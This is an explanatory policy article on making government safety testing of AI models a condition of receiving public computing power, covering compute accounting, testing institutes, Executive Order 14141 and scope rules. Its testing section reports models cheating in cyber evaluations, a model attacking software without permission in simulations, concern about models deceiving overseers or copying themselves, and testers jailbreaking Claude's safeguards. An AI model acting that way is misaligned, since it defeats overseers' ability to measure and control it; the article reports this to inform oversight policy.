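# Public computing power in exchange for government safety testing of AI models

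## What public compute and government model testing are

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models on thousands of specialised chips, and the chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity cost more than most universities and young companies can afford. Several governments have begun to supply public compute, which is computing power for AI that a state owns, pays for or lends. A few governments have also set up offices that test new AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. Some researchers and officials have proposed joining the two through a testing condition, under which a developer that accepts public compute agrees to submit its models to the government's testers.

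### Counting compute

Training means running a model over a large body of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. Almost all of this work is simple arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The total number of FLOP in training is a common measure of a model's scale. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), that total depends on the size of the model, the volume of data and how many times the developer reuses the data, among other things. Training usually runs on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU-hour, a common unit for grants and cloud bills, is one GPU running for one hour.

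GPU-hours can be converted to FLOP using the chip's speed. If a GPU can perform 10^15 operations a second, a round figure for a data-centre chip, and software achieves 40% of that speed in practice, the GPU completes 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, in an hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 7 million GPU-hours, which is 29 days on 10,000 GPUs or about nine and a half months on 1,000.

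Governments tend to describe their machines by speed instead. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded AI supercomputers. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) gives its speed as 21 exaFLOPS, or 21 × 10^18 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the whole resource would finish the 10^25-operation training run in about two weeks, and a project with a tenth of the resource would need about four and a half months. Both times are probably too short, because headline speeds for AI machines usually assume low-precision arithmetic that training can only partly use. DSIT plans to reach 420 exaFLOPS by 2030.

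### Forms of state help

Time on a public supercomputer is the simplest form of help. DSIT divides its capacity into three tracks: short projects open to academic, public-sector and industrial users; longer allocations for scientific missions such as fusion or medical research; and guaranteed capacity for two government bodies. One of these, the Sovereign AI Unit, passes its share on to companies it sponsors. The other is the country's AI testing institute, so the testers share computing capacity with some of the developers they might test.

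A state can also buy or rent GPUs and pass them on. South Korea runs a competition to develop a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build on, and its support includes Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reported in August that the government had narrowed the field to three teams. A looser arrangement is a voucher, which gives the recipient credit to spend with a commercial cloud provider. The government may then see little of the project beyond an invoice.

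Leases of public land and help with electricity are further from public compute, because the state supplies inputs to compute rather than compute itself. A private company still buys its own chips and builds its own data centre. The United States took this route with Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, which offered federal sites. Britain's AI Growth Zones are similar. DSIT eases access to land and grid power for the private firms that build there, and it wants a core group of sites able to serve at least 500 megawatts each by 2030.

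The difference matters because DSIT expects public infrastructure to remain a small share of Britain's compute. It has set aside just over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource by 2030, while the largest cloud companies committed more than $300 billion to compute infrastructure in 2025. A company that can spend at that rate has little need for a few weeks on a public supercomputer, but it may well need land and a grid connection.

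### The testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute began as a task force in 2023. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and got each of them to promise his government access to new models before release. The task force became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025.

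Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and it recently changed its name again. NIST's current description of its work, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main concerns. Nearly all of the record so far uses the name CAISI.

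The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, shortly before parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which provides for it (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). At the opening, its first director described its role as supporting Korean companies, not regulating them (The Korea Times, 2024). The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* singles out the risks that models will help with chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without consent.

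Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), from a Korean business daily, puts AI safety evaluation staff at 200 in Britain, 34 in the United States and 6 in Korea. Developers give the British and American testers access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and no law requires them to. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that when testing is purely voluntary, it is hard to avoid having to preserve good relations with the companies. Making testing a condition of receiving public compute would give the state something besides good relations to offer developers in exchange for access.

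### What happens in a pre-release test

Testing requires access to the model, which companies have guarded closely. In 2023 British officials asked AI companies for their models' weights, which would have let them inspect the models' inner workings and run them on government machines. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, and TIME reports that officials later conceded in private that they should not have asked. The two sides settled on remote access, in which testers query a model on the company's computers. The company keeps no logs of the tests, since a developer that could watch them might tune its model to pass. Testers do not enter classified information. They ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, reasoning that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice on the first could do so on the second.

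Testing a model only through a chat window can miss harmful abilities, because the model may know how to do something harmful but refuse to help, and a determined user may find a way round the refusal. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, therefore asks for a "helpful only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse, as well as the version meant for release. It also asks for the ability to switch safeguards on and off, permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and regular talks with the company's own evaluators. In the United States, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, states that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

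The testers do much of their work before the model arrives. Because a release date may be close, the UK institute designs its tests in advance and drafts the outline of the report, including the kind of claim it expects to make. It then measures what the model can do. Its 2024 pilot scheme had three tiers:

- Automated question sets and tasks, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
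- Hand-made attempts to draw out the model's best performance, with some probing by outside experts, over another one to two weeks. A worrying result in the first tier triggers these.
- Full expert probing, known as red teaming, and sometimes trials that compare people using the model with people using ordinary internet search. This tier can take several weeks, and the institute keeps it for large jumps in ability or alarming findings.

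A common cybersecurity test is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Harder versions simulate a whole attack. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its publications, records that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. For biology and chemistry, testers ask the model open-ended questions, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by specialists. Tests for loss of control check whether a model can act for long periods without supervision and whether it oversteps its instructions. In simulations that the institute described in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software that other systems depend on without having permission, and did so more often than the company's earlier models.

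All of these scores are uncertain. The institute found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and it also found that measured ability rises when testers let a model use more compute during the test. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers did not try hard enough to get it to.

To test a model's safeguards, testers take the version meant for the public and try to get past its refusals, a practice called jailbreaking. When the British and American institutes jointly examined a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release in 2024, they found that they could routinely circumvent its safeguards. The UK institute aims to report such findings early enough for the developer to strengthen the safeguards before launch.

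The report goes to the developer, who decides what to do next. A test can reveal a hazard, but a clean report cannot establish that a model is safe. Both the AI Security Institute and Irving have said bluntly that the science is too young to rule out every danger.

The British institute has published many results, including joint reports on Claude and on OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but has often withheld findings to protect security and commercial secrets. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In June, 이 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that the Korean institute would gradually release results it had kept private since it opened.

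### The terms of the bargain, and why compute

"Compute in exchange for testing" can describe very different deals. The condition might cover only models made with the public compute (model-level scope), or all of a recipient's relevant models, whoever paid for the chips (developer-level scope). The developer might give testers a chat window, a version without safeguards, or the weights. Testing could happen once before launch or at intervals, including after release. The AI Security Institute prefers testing at intervals because a major update or a new tool can give an old model new abilities.

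Testing arrangements also differ in what can happen after the tests. Under information-only testing, the government and the developer learn what the testers found, but the developer may release the model regardless. A release veto would let the state forbid or suspend the release. The difference matters most for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Public research funding also often requires recipients to publish their results, and sometimes their models, so a recipient could have one obligation to release a model and another to wait.

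One reason to attach conditions to compute rather than to a cash grant is that compute is easier to monitor and control. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other ingredients of AI, chiefly data and algorithms, and with finished models. Chips are physical, so an official can count them and measure their speed, and whoever controls a chip can stop others from using it. Two users cannot use the same processor time, so somebody has to allocate it. By contrast, people can copy a public algorithm or set of weights at almost no cost. A state that lends compute already has each recipient's application and a usage record, from which it can estimate how large a model the recipient could have trained.

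Training compute is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, and that a small specialised model may be dangerous even if its training used little. A testing condition that applied to every recipient of public compute would cover such a model, which a FLOP threshold would miss.

The state also allocates compute before the model exists. This is a good time to ask the developer to agree to testing, because it still wants the compute and has not yet built anything it might be reluctant to show. But by the time there is a model to test, the developer has used the GPU-hours it was given, and the state must rely on the terms of the agreement or on withholding any compute it has not yet provided.

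## The proposals, and the US order that came closest to applying one

Researchers proposed a form of this bargain to the British government in 2022. The government's *Future of Compute Review* opened that June, with an independent panel to consider what computing capacity the country would need. The call for evidence included a question about the risks of growing compute use, and two groups of AI governance researchers answered that using large amounts of compute should bring extra scrutiny, through reviews of research projects and monitoring of heavy users. Government testing of the resulting models became part of the bargain later, in a US executive order of January 2025.

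### Tiered access to public compute

In *Future of Compute Review*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, Heim and Anderljung (2022) proposed that any British compute fund should have tiers. A compute fund is a public pool of computing time or credits, mainly for academics. Researchers who received more compute would have to do more to show that they were working responsibly, for example by foreseeing and preventing harm from their model. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and more capable models have more uses, including harmful ones, so the size of an allocation is a rough guide to how much care a project needs. Heim and Anderljung added that because compute is scarce, the government has to choose between applicants anyway and could consider their conduct as well as the scientific merit of their work.

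A review done when computing power is allocated can examine plans and working habits, but there is no model to test yet. The recommendation also did not set a threshold in GPU-hours or FLOP or name a reviewer.

For finished models, Heim and Anderljung suggested that the fund include equipment for hosting them behind an application programming interface (API), through which people send queries to a model without holding its weights. The host can see what people use the model for and block some requests. Their example was a drug-discovery system that scientists had set to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It produced several that were predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A host could withhold any result above a chosen level of toxicity. Outside researchers could use the same interface to examine influential models, such as those that public bodies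 use to detect tax fraud. But the fund would only have offered hosting as a service, and recipients of compute would not have had to submit their models to it.

The other group, led by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked beyond public compute. Its paper, *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022), had five authors, two of them Anthropic employees. The paper asked for more academic compute and, separately, for the government to monitor compute use across AI development, in tiers set by the amount of compute. It said monitoring would help officials learn about potentially dangerous projects and give them a practical way to intervene. This scheme could cover a company training on its own chips, whereas Heim and Anderljung's tiers would reach only those who took compute from the state.

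The panel reported in March 2023 and recommended the AI Research Resource. Authors of both submissions, joined by Girish Sastry of OpenAI, thought it had neglected the risks. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, complained that the panel had given the dangers of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and no practical recommendations. They offered four ideas of their own:

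- Tiered access to the AI Research Resource, in which users of larger amounts would have "to demonstrate responsible use or subject systems to external review or scrutiny".
- A duty on companies to report training runs above a very high threshold, and possibly in future to apply for a licence. A voluntary pilot could come first.
- Identity and background checks by compute providers on their largest customers, like the checks that banks make against money laundering.
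- Academic access, through an API, to the large models of private companies.

Only tiered access is a condition on public compute. It is also closer to a testing condition than anything in the 2022 submissions, because outsiders might examine the system itself. The word "or" weakens it, since a recipient could meet the requirement by demonstrating responsible use, without opening the system to anyone. The group also did not say who would examine the system, or whether they would do so before its release. Britain had no AI Safety Institute to do this until that November.

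Tiered access was also poorly suited to the models that worried the group most. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted to govern general-purpose models at leading companies and leave most research alone. But the AI Research Resource was meant to narrow the gap between academia and industry, and the leading companies already had their own compute. Conditions on the resource would have applied mainly to academics, which may be why the group also wanted reporting duties and customer checks that would apply regardless of who owned the chips. In 2025, DSIT promised a new way of allocating the resource, aiming to direct compute towards the highest-impact research.

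### Testing by law, and state help with other conditions

Some later proposals call for government bodies to test models, but they would make testing a legal duty whether or not the developer receives state help. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require audits of every model above a compute threshold. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would evaluate the models at intervals during development, with partial or full access to their inner workings. The treaty would use compute only to determine which models need an audit.

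Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closer to proposing an exchange. He suggests that access to advanced chips and large-scale compute could depend on joining a regulatory scheme that includes sharing safety test results. However, governments would then control who can obtain chips, which is a much stronger power than setting conditions on the use of computers they own.

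Other researchers doubt that testing should be so central. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, proposed an international body to set standards for compute use. According to CFG's *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, evaluations come too late, and their methods are too weak to predict how a model will behave outside the test. CFG preferred controls before training begins. Owners of large computing clusters would register the clusters, verify each user's identity and report what that user intended to do. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a government that lends compute can use both tests and earlier controls, because it has to find out who the applicants are and what they plan before it allocates anything.

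*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that compute is the wrong basis for governing frontier AI within the United States. It argues that limiting domestic access to compute would be senseless, and that controls built into chips would create a security weakness or a government backdoor. People can also run sophisticated models on their own machines, and can increasingly train modest ones on scattered hardware. A testing condition on public compute requires no limits on private chips and no backdoor, but the point about other hardware still applies, since a developer that can train elsewhere can turn down the state's terms.

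American proposals for an exchange have mostly asked developers for something other than testing. Early in 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called in *Special Compute Zones* for the government to speed up permits and help finance power plants for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, companies would have to protect their technology against the most capable foreign hackers. IFP reasoned that AI companies are racing each other, so a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind one that does not. Offering faster access to energy only to companies that make the investment would make security a sensible commercial decision. The same reasoning could support pre-release testing, which also takes time that a rival might not spend, but IFP did not make that argument.

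IFP also pointed to precedents for attaching conditions to federal support. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, the Commerce Department can demand regular reports on security and take money back from companies that break the terms. Electricity grid grants in 2009 required every recipient to carry out a cybersecurity plan. Such conditions are ordinary practice in the United States, although methods for inspecting a factory's security are better established than methods for evaluating an AI model.

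Developers have proposed bargains too. Daniel Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, describes an OpenAI plan for economic zones where companies would get faster regulatory approval in exchange for commitments to local communities. Critics of the industry want far heavier conditions. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, from 2026, calls on Congress to require public ownership of data centres on federal land, round-the-clock renewable energy and monthly reporting, none of which concerns model testing.

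Another route is to make testing a condition of government purchases. *Advocacy Group Calls for AI Safety Reviews Before Government Sales* (Miller, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, wanted a safety evaluation of any advanced model before its developer could sell it to the US government. Developers that wanted the government as a customer would then have a reason to cooperate even if they needed no public compute or land.

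### What Executive Order 14141 offered

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. His successor revoked it that July. The order directed the Defense and Energy departments each to identify, if possible, at least three sites on their land where private companies could build a "frontier AI data center". To qualify, a data centre had to be able to produce, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art in performance or training compute. The order gave no FLOP figure, so the standard would have risen as the field advanced.

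The departments had until 31 March 2025 to invite bids and until 30 June to announce the winners. The order set targets of 1 January 2026 for starting construction and the end of 2027 for full operation.

Winners would receive a site, priority in federal permitting and help with grid connections, but no subsidy. They would have to lease the land at fair market value and pay for the data centre, its power supply and the government's environmental reviews. The main benefit to them would be a faster start. Projects of this type often take years to gain permits and start construction, according to Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), a law firm's briefing for potential bidders.

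Bidders had to describe the frontier training they planned for the site and the security measures they would take. The departments would judge the bids on at least sixteen criteria, including safety and security measures, sound governance and plans for commercialising model weights. Government evaluation of models appeared among the ten lease terms in section 4(h), not among these criteria. A White House press release from the same day, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described the terms as contractual obligations that would hold AI developers accountable.

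### The lease terms on models and security

Clause (v), the testing condition, required companies that owned or operated frontier data centres under the programme to sign a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". The memorandum would cover any model that a company built, obtained, altered, ran or stored at the site or while working there, which could include models trained elsewhere. The evaluations would assess "national-security or other significant risks", so the institute could have tested for risks beyond weapons and cyberattacks.

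Clause (v) would have turned a voluntary agreement with the institute into part of the price of a federal site.

Clause (iv) required lessees to follow standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, covering everything from buildings and equipment to model weights. The AI Safety Institute and NIST would select the standards in consultation with defence, energy and intelligence officials. The clause also required the institute to evaluate the security implications of publicly available AI models that it considered globally significant. This requirement did not depend on anyone signing a lease, and the institute would not have needed the developer's help to evaluate open-weight models.

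Clause (vii) was about making AI useful to the national-security agencies. Companies with data centres on federal sites would have to collaborate on "regularly recurring assessments" of what the models developed there meant for national security. The clause did not set an interval for the assessments. It also covered fewer models than clause (v), since it excluded models trained elsewhere and only run on the site.

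The same clause required companies to give the government access to their models as a customer, for national-security applications and on terms at least as favourable as market rates. An agency that buys access gets a working product, but not necessarily what a tester needs, such as a version without safeguards or permission to fine-tune. According to the White House press release, evaluations would cover both risks and ways in which models could advance national-security objectives, so a developer could reasonably have wondered whether the government was acting as an inspector or a buyer.

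Clause (vi) required companies to report who had invested in the infrastructure and in the models running on it, and to limit the involvement of anyone the Defense or Energy secretary considered a security concern.

### Where the testing clause stopped

These terms would have bound a company only once officials wrote them into a lease, and the order did not always require officials to do so. The two secretaries had to require the terms only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities" and with national defence, national security or the public interest. A secretary who judged that a testing clause would harm the public interest, perhaps by driving away bidders, could have dropped or weakened it. Outsiders could not have sued to restore it, because under its closing provisions the order created no rights enforceable in court.

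If clause (v) had gone into a lease unchanged, the company would have had to sign a memorandum, but the order set few requirements for what the memorandum contained. Although the rest of the section was full of dates, the clause did not say when the parties had to sign or when testing had to begin, and it did not mention the release of a model. A company could have signed, trained a model and released it to the public before letting the institute evaluate it, without breaching the clause.

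The order also left the depth of access to negotiation. "Collaborative" evaluation could mean working directly with a model's weights or using a chat interface for a few days. The order set no standard for a model to meet and attached no consequence to a bad result, which makes the clause a case of information-only testing. It also did not specify who would see the information. A company that signed a memorandum of understanding and then cooperated grudgingly might have risked little, because such memoranda usually record what the parties intend to do, and courts often decline to enforce them.

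Section 4(i) of Executive Order 14141 told the Defense Department to issue regulations within a year to protect computing hardware on its sites, with "appropriate penalties", and told the Energy Department to impose substantively the same requirements as far as the law allowed. The order set no similar penalties for the evaluation of models. The AI Now Institute's 2026 recommendations for federal support of data centres outline a stricter design. The government would automatically take back assistance in proportion to a breach, using independent data instead of the company's own word. Repeated breaches would end the assistance, require repayment with interest and bar the company from future support. Repayment would have had less force under the order, because its lessees received no subsidy to return. The obvious sanction was loss of the lease, and a government might hesitate to evict a multibillion-dollar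 data centre over a disagreement about testing.

There may have been good reasons for leaving so much open. The science of evaluation was young, and a deadline or pass mark fixed in January 2025 might have become outdated. The departments could also have added detail when they drafted the leases. But if a memorandum was negotiated after a company had won its site, the government would have been in a weak position to negotiate, because it would have wanted the data centre built on time.

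The clause also left a gap when one company owned the data centre and another developed the model. Clause (v) applied only to "non-Federal parties" that owned or operated the data centre, and the order defined those parties as private-sector entities that contracted with the Defense or Energy department under the programme. Yet other companies were plainly meant to use the sites. The order's selection criteria referred to training by "third-party partners", and clause (viii) required lessees to plan how they would offer spare compute to startups and small firms. Large AI projects often divide these roles between companies. OpenAI's Stargate data centres, for example, involve Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia as partners and SoftBank as a funder, according to Goetzel.

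If an infrastructure company had won a site and rented the finished data centre to an AI developer, the infrastructure company would have signed the memorandum and the developer would not. The memorandum would have covered the developer's models, since they were developed and stored at the site, but the infrastructure company would probably have had no right to give testers the weights or a version without safeguards. The company could have used the rental contract to require the developer to cooperate, but clause (v) did not oblige it to do so.

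## Which models the condition covers

Clause (v) of Executive Order 14141 covered models according to where a company developed, used or kept them. A government that lends computing power could draw the boundary in other ways. Four rules account for most of the options:

- The training-run rule covers only the model that results from training on public compute.
- The descendants rule covers that model and any later model derived from it.
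- The site rule uses the order's own wording, as the Federal Register printed it, and covers models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site".
- The developer rule covers all of the recipient's frontier models, meaning those near the state of the art, wherever it trained them.

The training-run and descendants rules have model-level scope, and the developer rule has developer-level scope. The site rule falls between them because it can cover a model developed without any public compute, but not models the developer keeps elsewhere.

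### The four rules applied to one developer

Suppose a developer pre-trains a language model on its own chips with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. The developer then fine-tunes the model with 10^24 FLOP of public compute. Finally, it uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a commercial cloud to distil the tuned model into a smaller one, which means training the smaller model to imitate the tuned model's outputs. The developer now has a base model, a tuned model and a small model. The small model costs the least to run, so it may be the one most customers use.

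| Rule | Base model | Tuned model | Small model | An easy way round the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Train a little more on private chips and release the result as a new model |
| Descendants | Not covered | Covered | Covered only if distilled models count as descendants | Use public compute to generate training data, and train the model elsewhere |
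| Site | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Keep the strongest models off the site |
| Developer | Covered | Covered | Depends on the definition of "frontier" | Apply for the compute through a subsidiary |

The training-run rule is the easiest to administer, because the state can check its own usage records to see which runs took place on its machines. A test of the tuned model would also reveal a good deal about the base model, since the fine-tuning used only 2% as much compute as the pre-training. But the small model would reach customers untested. The developer could even avoid the testing requirement for the tuned model by training it for one more day on private chips.

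EU officials faced a similar problem when they interpreted the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run. Any later work on it by the same developer, before or after release, is treated as work on the same model. A testing agreement could use this definition. In the example, the extra day of training would then not create a new model, and the agreement would also cover the base model, because the model's lifecycle began on the developer's private chips.

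The reach of the descendants rule depends on how it defines a descendant. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) details the definition in California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy of a covered model, or a copy that had been changed other than by fine-tuning, fine-tuned a limited amount, or combined with other software. This definition would probably have missed the small model, because it included only copies, and a distilled model has new weights, usually fewer of them.

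That would be a large gap, because distillation can pass on much of a model's ability with relatively little compute. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less training compute.

A definition can also be too broad. At the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. No testing body could examine that many. The Commission therefore suggests that a company that modifies someone else's model should take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards a legal threshold once it exceeds 15% of that compute. They calculate from published data that 14.4% more training compute is about the smallest increase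 that produces a statistically detectable improvement in general performance.

The fine-tuning in the example falls far below both cut-offs, but it could still matter because a developer can teach a model a narrow and dangerous skill without improving it in general. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge one method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Dividing descendants by who makes them may work better. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines, stresses that the one-third cut-off never applies to the original developer. A testing condition could likewise cover every descendant that the recipient makes and none made by others, who never signed the agreement.

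The site rule covers the base model because the developer has to copy the weights onto the state's machines before it can fine-tune them, and so has "stored" and "modified" the model there. The order's narrower clause (vii) would probably have covered only the tuned model. Neither clause clearly covers the small model. If the tuned model had generated the small model's training examples while running at the site, the government could argue that the small model arose "in the course of work performed on the site", but the developer could avoid that argument by generating the examples elsewhere.

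The same wording would cover far too many models on a shared public supercomputer. Researchers routinely download open-weight models to compare them with their own, and each download would count as a model "stored at the site". The rule makes more sense for a leased site with one tenant.

### Whether to cover the whole developer

A company's most dangerous model is usually its most capable one, which may never use public computing power. If the condition covers only models that do (model-level scope), a company could train a harmless translation model on the state's chips, submit it for testing and withhold its most capable model.

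Compute is also interchangeable. If a company uses public chips for work it would otherwise have done on its own chips, it frees the same amount of private capacity for its frontier model. The public has then helped to build that model, although no usage record would show it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* favours regulating companies rather than models. It points out that the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from training after pre-training, were plainly at the frontier but fell outside the thresholds lawmakers had designed. Developers may also move to continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing, and it would then be hard to say which model a contract referred to. Placing the obligation on the developer avoids part of this problem, though testers would still have to choose a version to test.

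The main objection to developer-level scope is that it is too demanding. Because compute is interchangeable, the state can fairly claim some part in the frontier model, but only in proportion to the compute it lent. In the example, public compute supplied 10^24 of 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or less than 2%. A company might reasonably refuse to open all its strongest models to the government in return for that much compute.

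The objection is strongest for the companies where developer-level scope makes a difference. A startup that trains its only serious model on public compute faces the same test under either scope. Developer-level scope covers more models only when the recipient has substantial compute of its own, and those companies can most easily do without public compute.

It may also be unclear who the developer is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that rules based on the properties of a company can bring in large firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. This could happen in South Korea, where the government chose a consortium of 32 companies and institutions in September 2026 to build a national cybersecurity model with public GPUs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). Members include Korea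 Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs nuclear plants. A condition covering "the recipient" could apply to all 32 members or only to the one that signs the contract. If it covered only the signatory, a consortium could choose a member with no frontier models to sign.

Some benefits are large enough to justify wide duties. A company can replace a modest grant of computing time by renting from a cloud provider, but it cannot easily replace the newest AI chips, which Belfield would reserve for developers that accept oversight. A site for a frontier data center is more like the chips than the grant. The condition could therefore cover more models as the benefit grows. A recipient of a modest grant would submit the model it trained, the base model it started from and any descendants it made, including distilled ones. A company that received a large site, or most of its compute, would submit all its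 frontier models.

### Compute thresholds and what grants can train

A government testing body cannot spend weeks on every model in scope, so the agreement also needs a criterion for choosing which ones to test. Most existing rules use training compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that President Trump has since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

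The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate training compute from chip time, peak speed and utilisation (the share of peak speed the software achieves). The calculations below assume 40% utilisation and a single training run that uses the whole grant.

One million GPU-hours is the most that a British startup can receive under Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. An H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. The total is

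10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a seventh of the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26-operation run at roughly $100 million, and at that rate the grant is worth about $1.4 million.

The Korean government's offer to the cybersecurity consortium is larger: up to 256 B200 chips for ten months, or about 2.6 × 10^7 seconds. With a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second for each chip, this gives

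256 × 2.6 × 10^7 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is also below 10^25. Both figures are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because developers spend part of any grant on experiments and failed runs. Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* reported that the ministry would supply the Korean chips in stages until July 2027, so the consortium may not have all 256 from the start.

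The result also depends on how operations are counted, which a contract would have to specify. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A B200 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. If the consortium trained in 8-bit and kept the same utilisation, the same chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold.

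Private chips make a bigger difference in the Korean case. The consortium plans to add 4,000 B200s from Naver Cloud and 256 H200s from LG, so private chips would outnumber the state's by nearly 17 to 1. The 4,000 B200s alone could perform 10^25 operations in about a month. The consortium will also start from two existing models, Naver's HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE, and the Commission's method also counts the compute used to train those. A testing condition that counted only the state's share would therefore understate the total. The condition would need to count all training compute, so the developer would have to disclose what it used elsewhere.

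Compute is harder to count for distilled models. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the original, larger model but includes the compute used to generate any non-public training data. The small model in the example would therefore start at 2 × 10^24 FLOP and probably remain below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for savings of up to a factor of ten when a developer reuses a model. On that basis, the small model would count as up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it over the threshold.

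Compute is still a useful first filter, since a government that lends it can check at least the compute it supplied. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using training compute alone, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that training compute should not directly determine high-stakes decisions.

It is also hard to decide where to set the compute threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reads the EU law as aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which implies raising the threshold as the frontier advances. By the end of 2024, about 20 models had passed 10^25 FLOP. A threshold that kept pace with the largest companies' models would soon exclude nearly every model that can be trained on a public grant. A lower threshold, or an additional trigger that does not depend on scale, would suit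 a testing condition better.

### Triggers based on capability or field

A capability trigger requires a full test when a model reaches a stated level of ability, for example in carrying out cyberattacks. It is closer to what governments care about, and it works for small distilled models as well as large ones. However, it requires some initial testing to determine which models need the full test. Heim and Koessler describe a way to reduce this work, using compute to select models for closer examination and then capability thresholds to sort them by risk. For public compute, a short set of automated questions could replace the compute filter. Every recipient would run it, and experts would examine the models with high scores. Because developers would have an interest in low scores, the testers would have to run the questions themselves or check the results.

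A trigger based on a project's research field is simpler. The application for public compute already describes the project, so the state can require a test whenever the work concerns a sensitive subject such as cyberattacks or pathogen design. Executive Order 14110 combined field and compute by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, 10^23 operations instead of 10^26.

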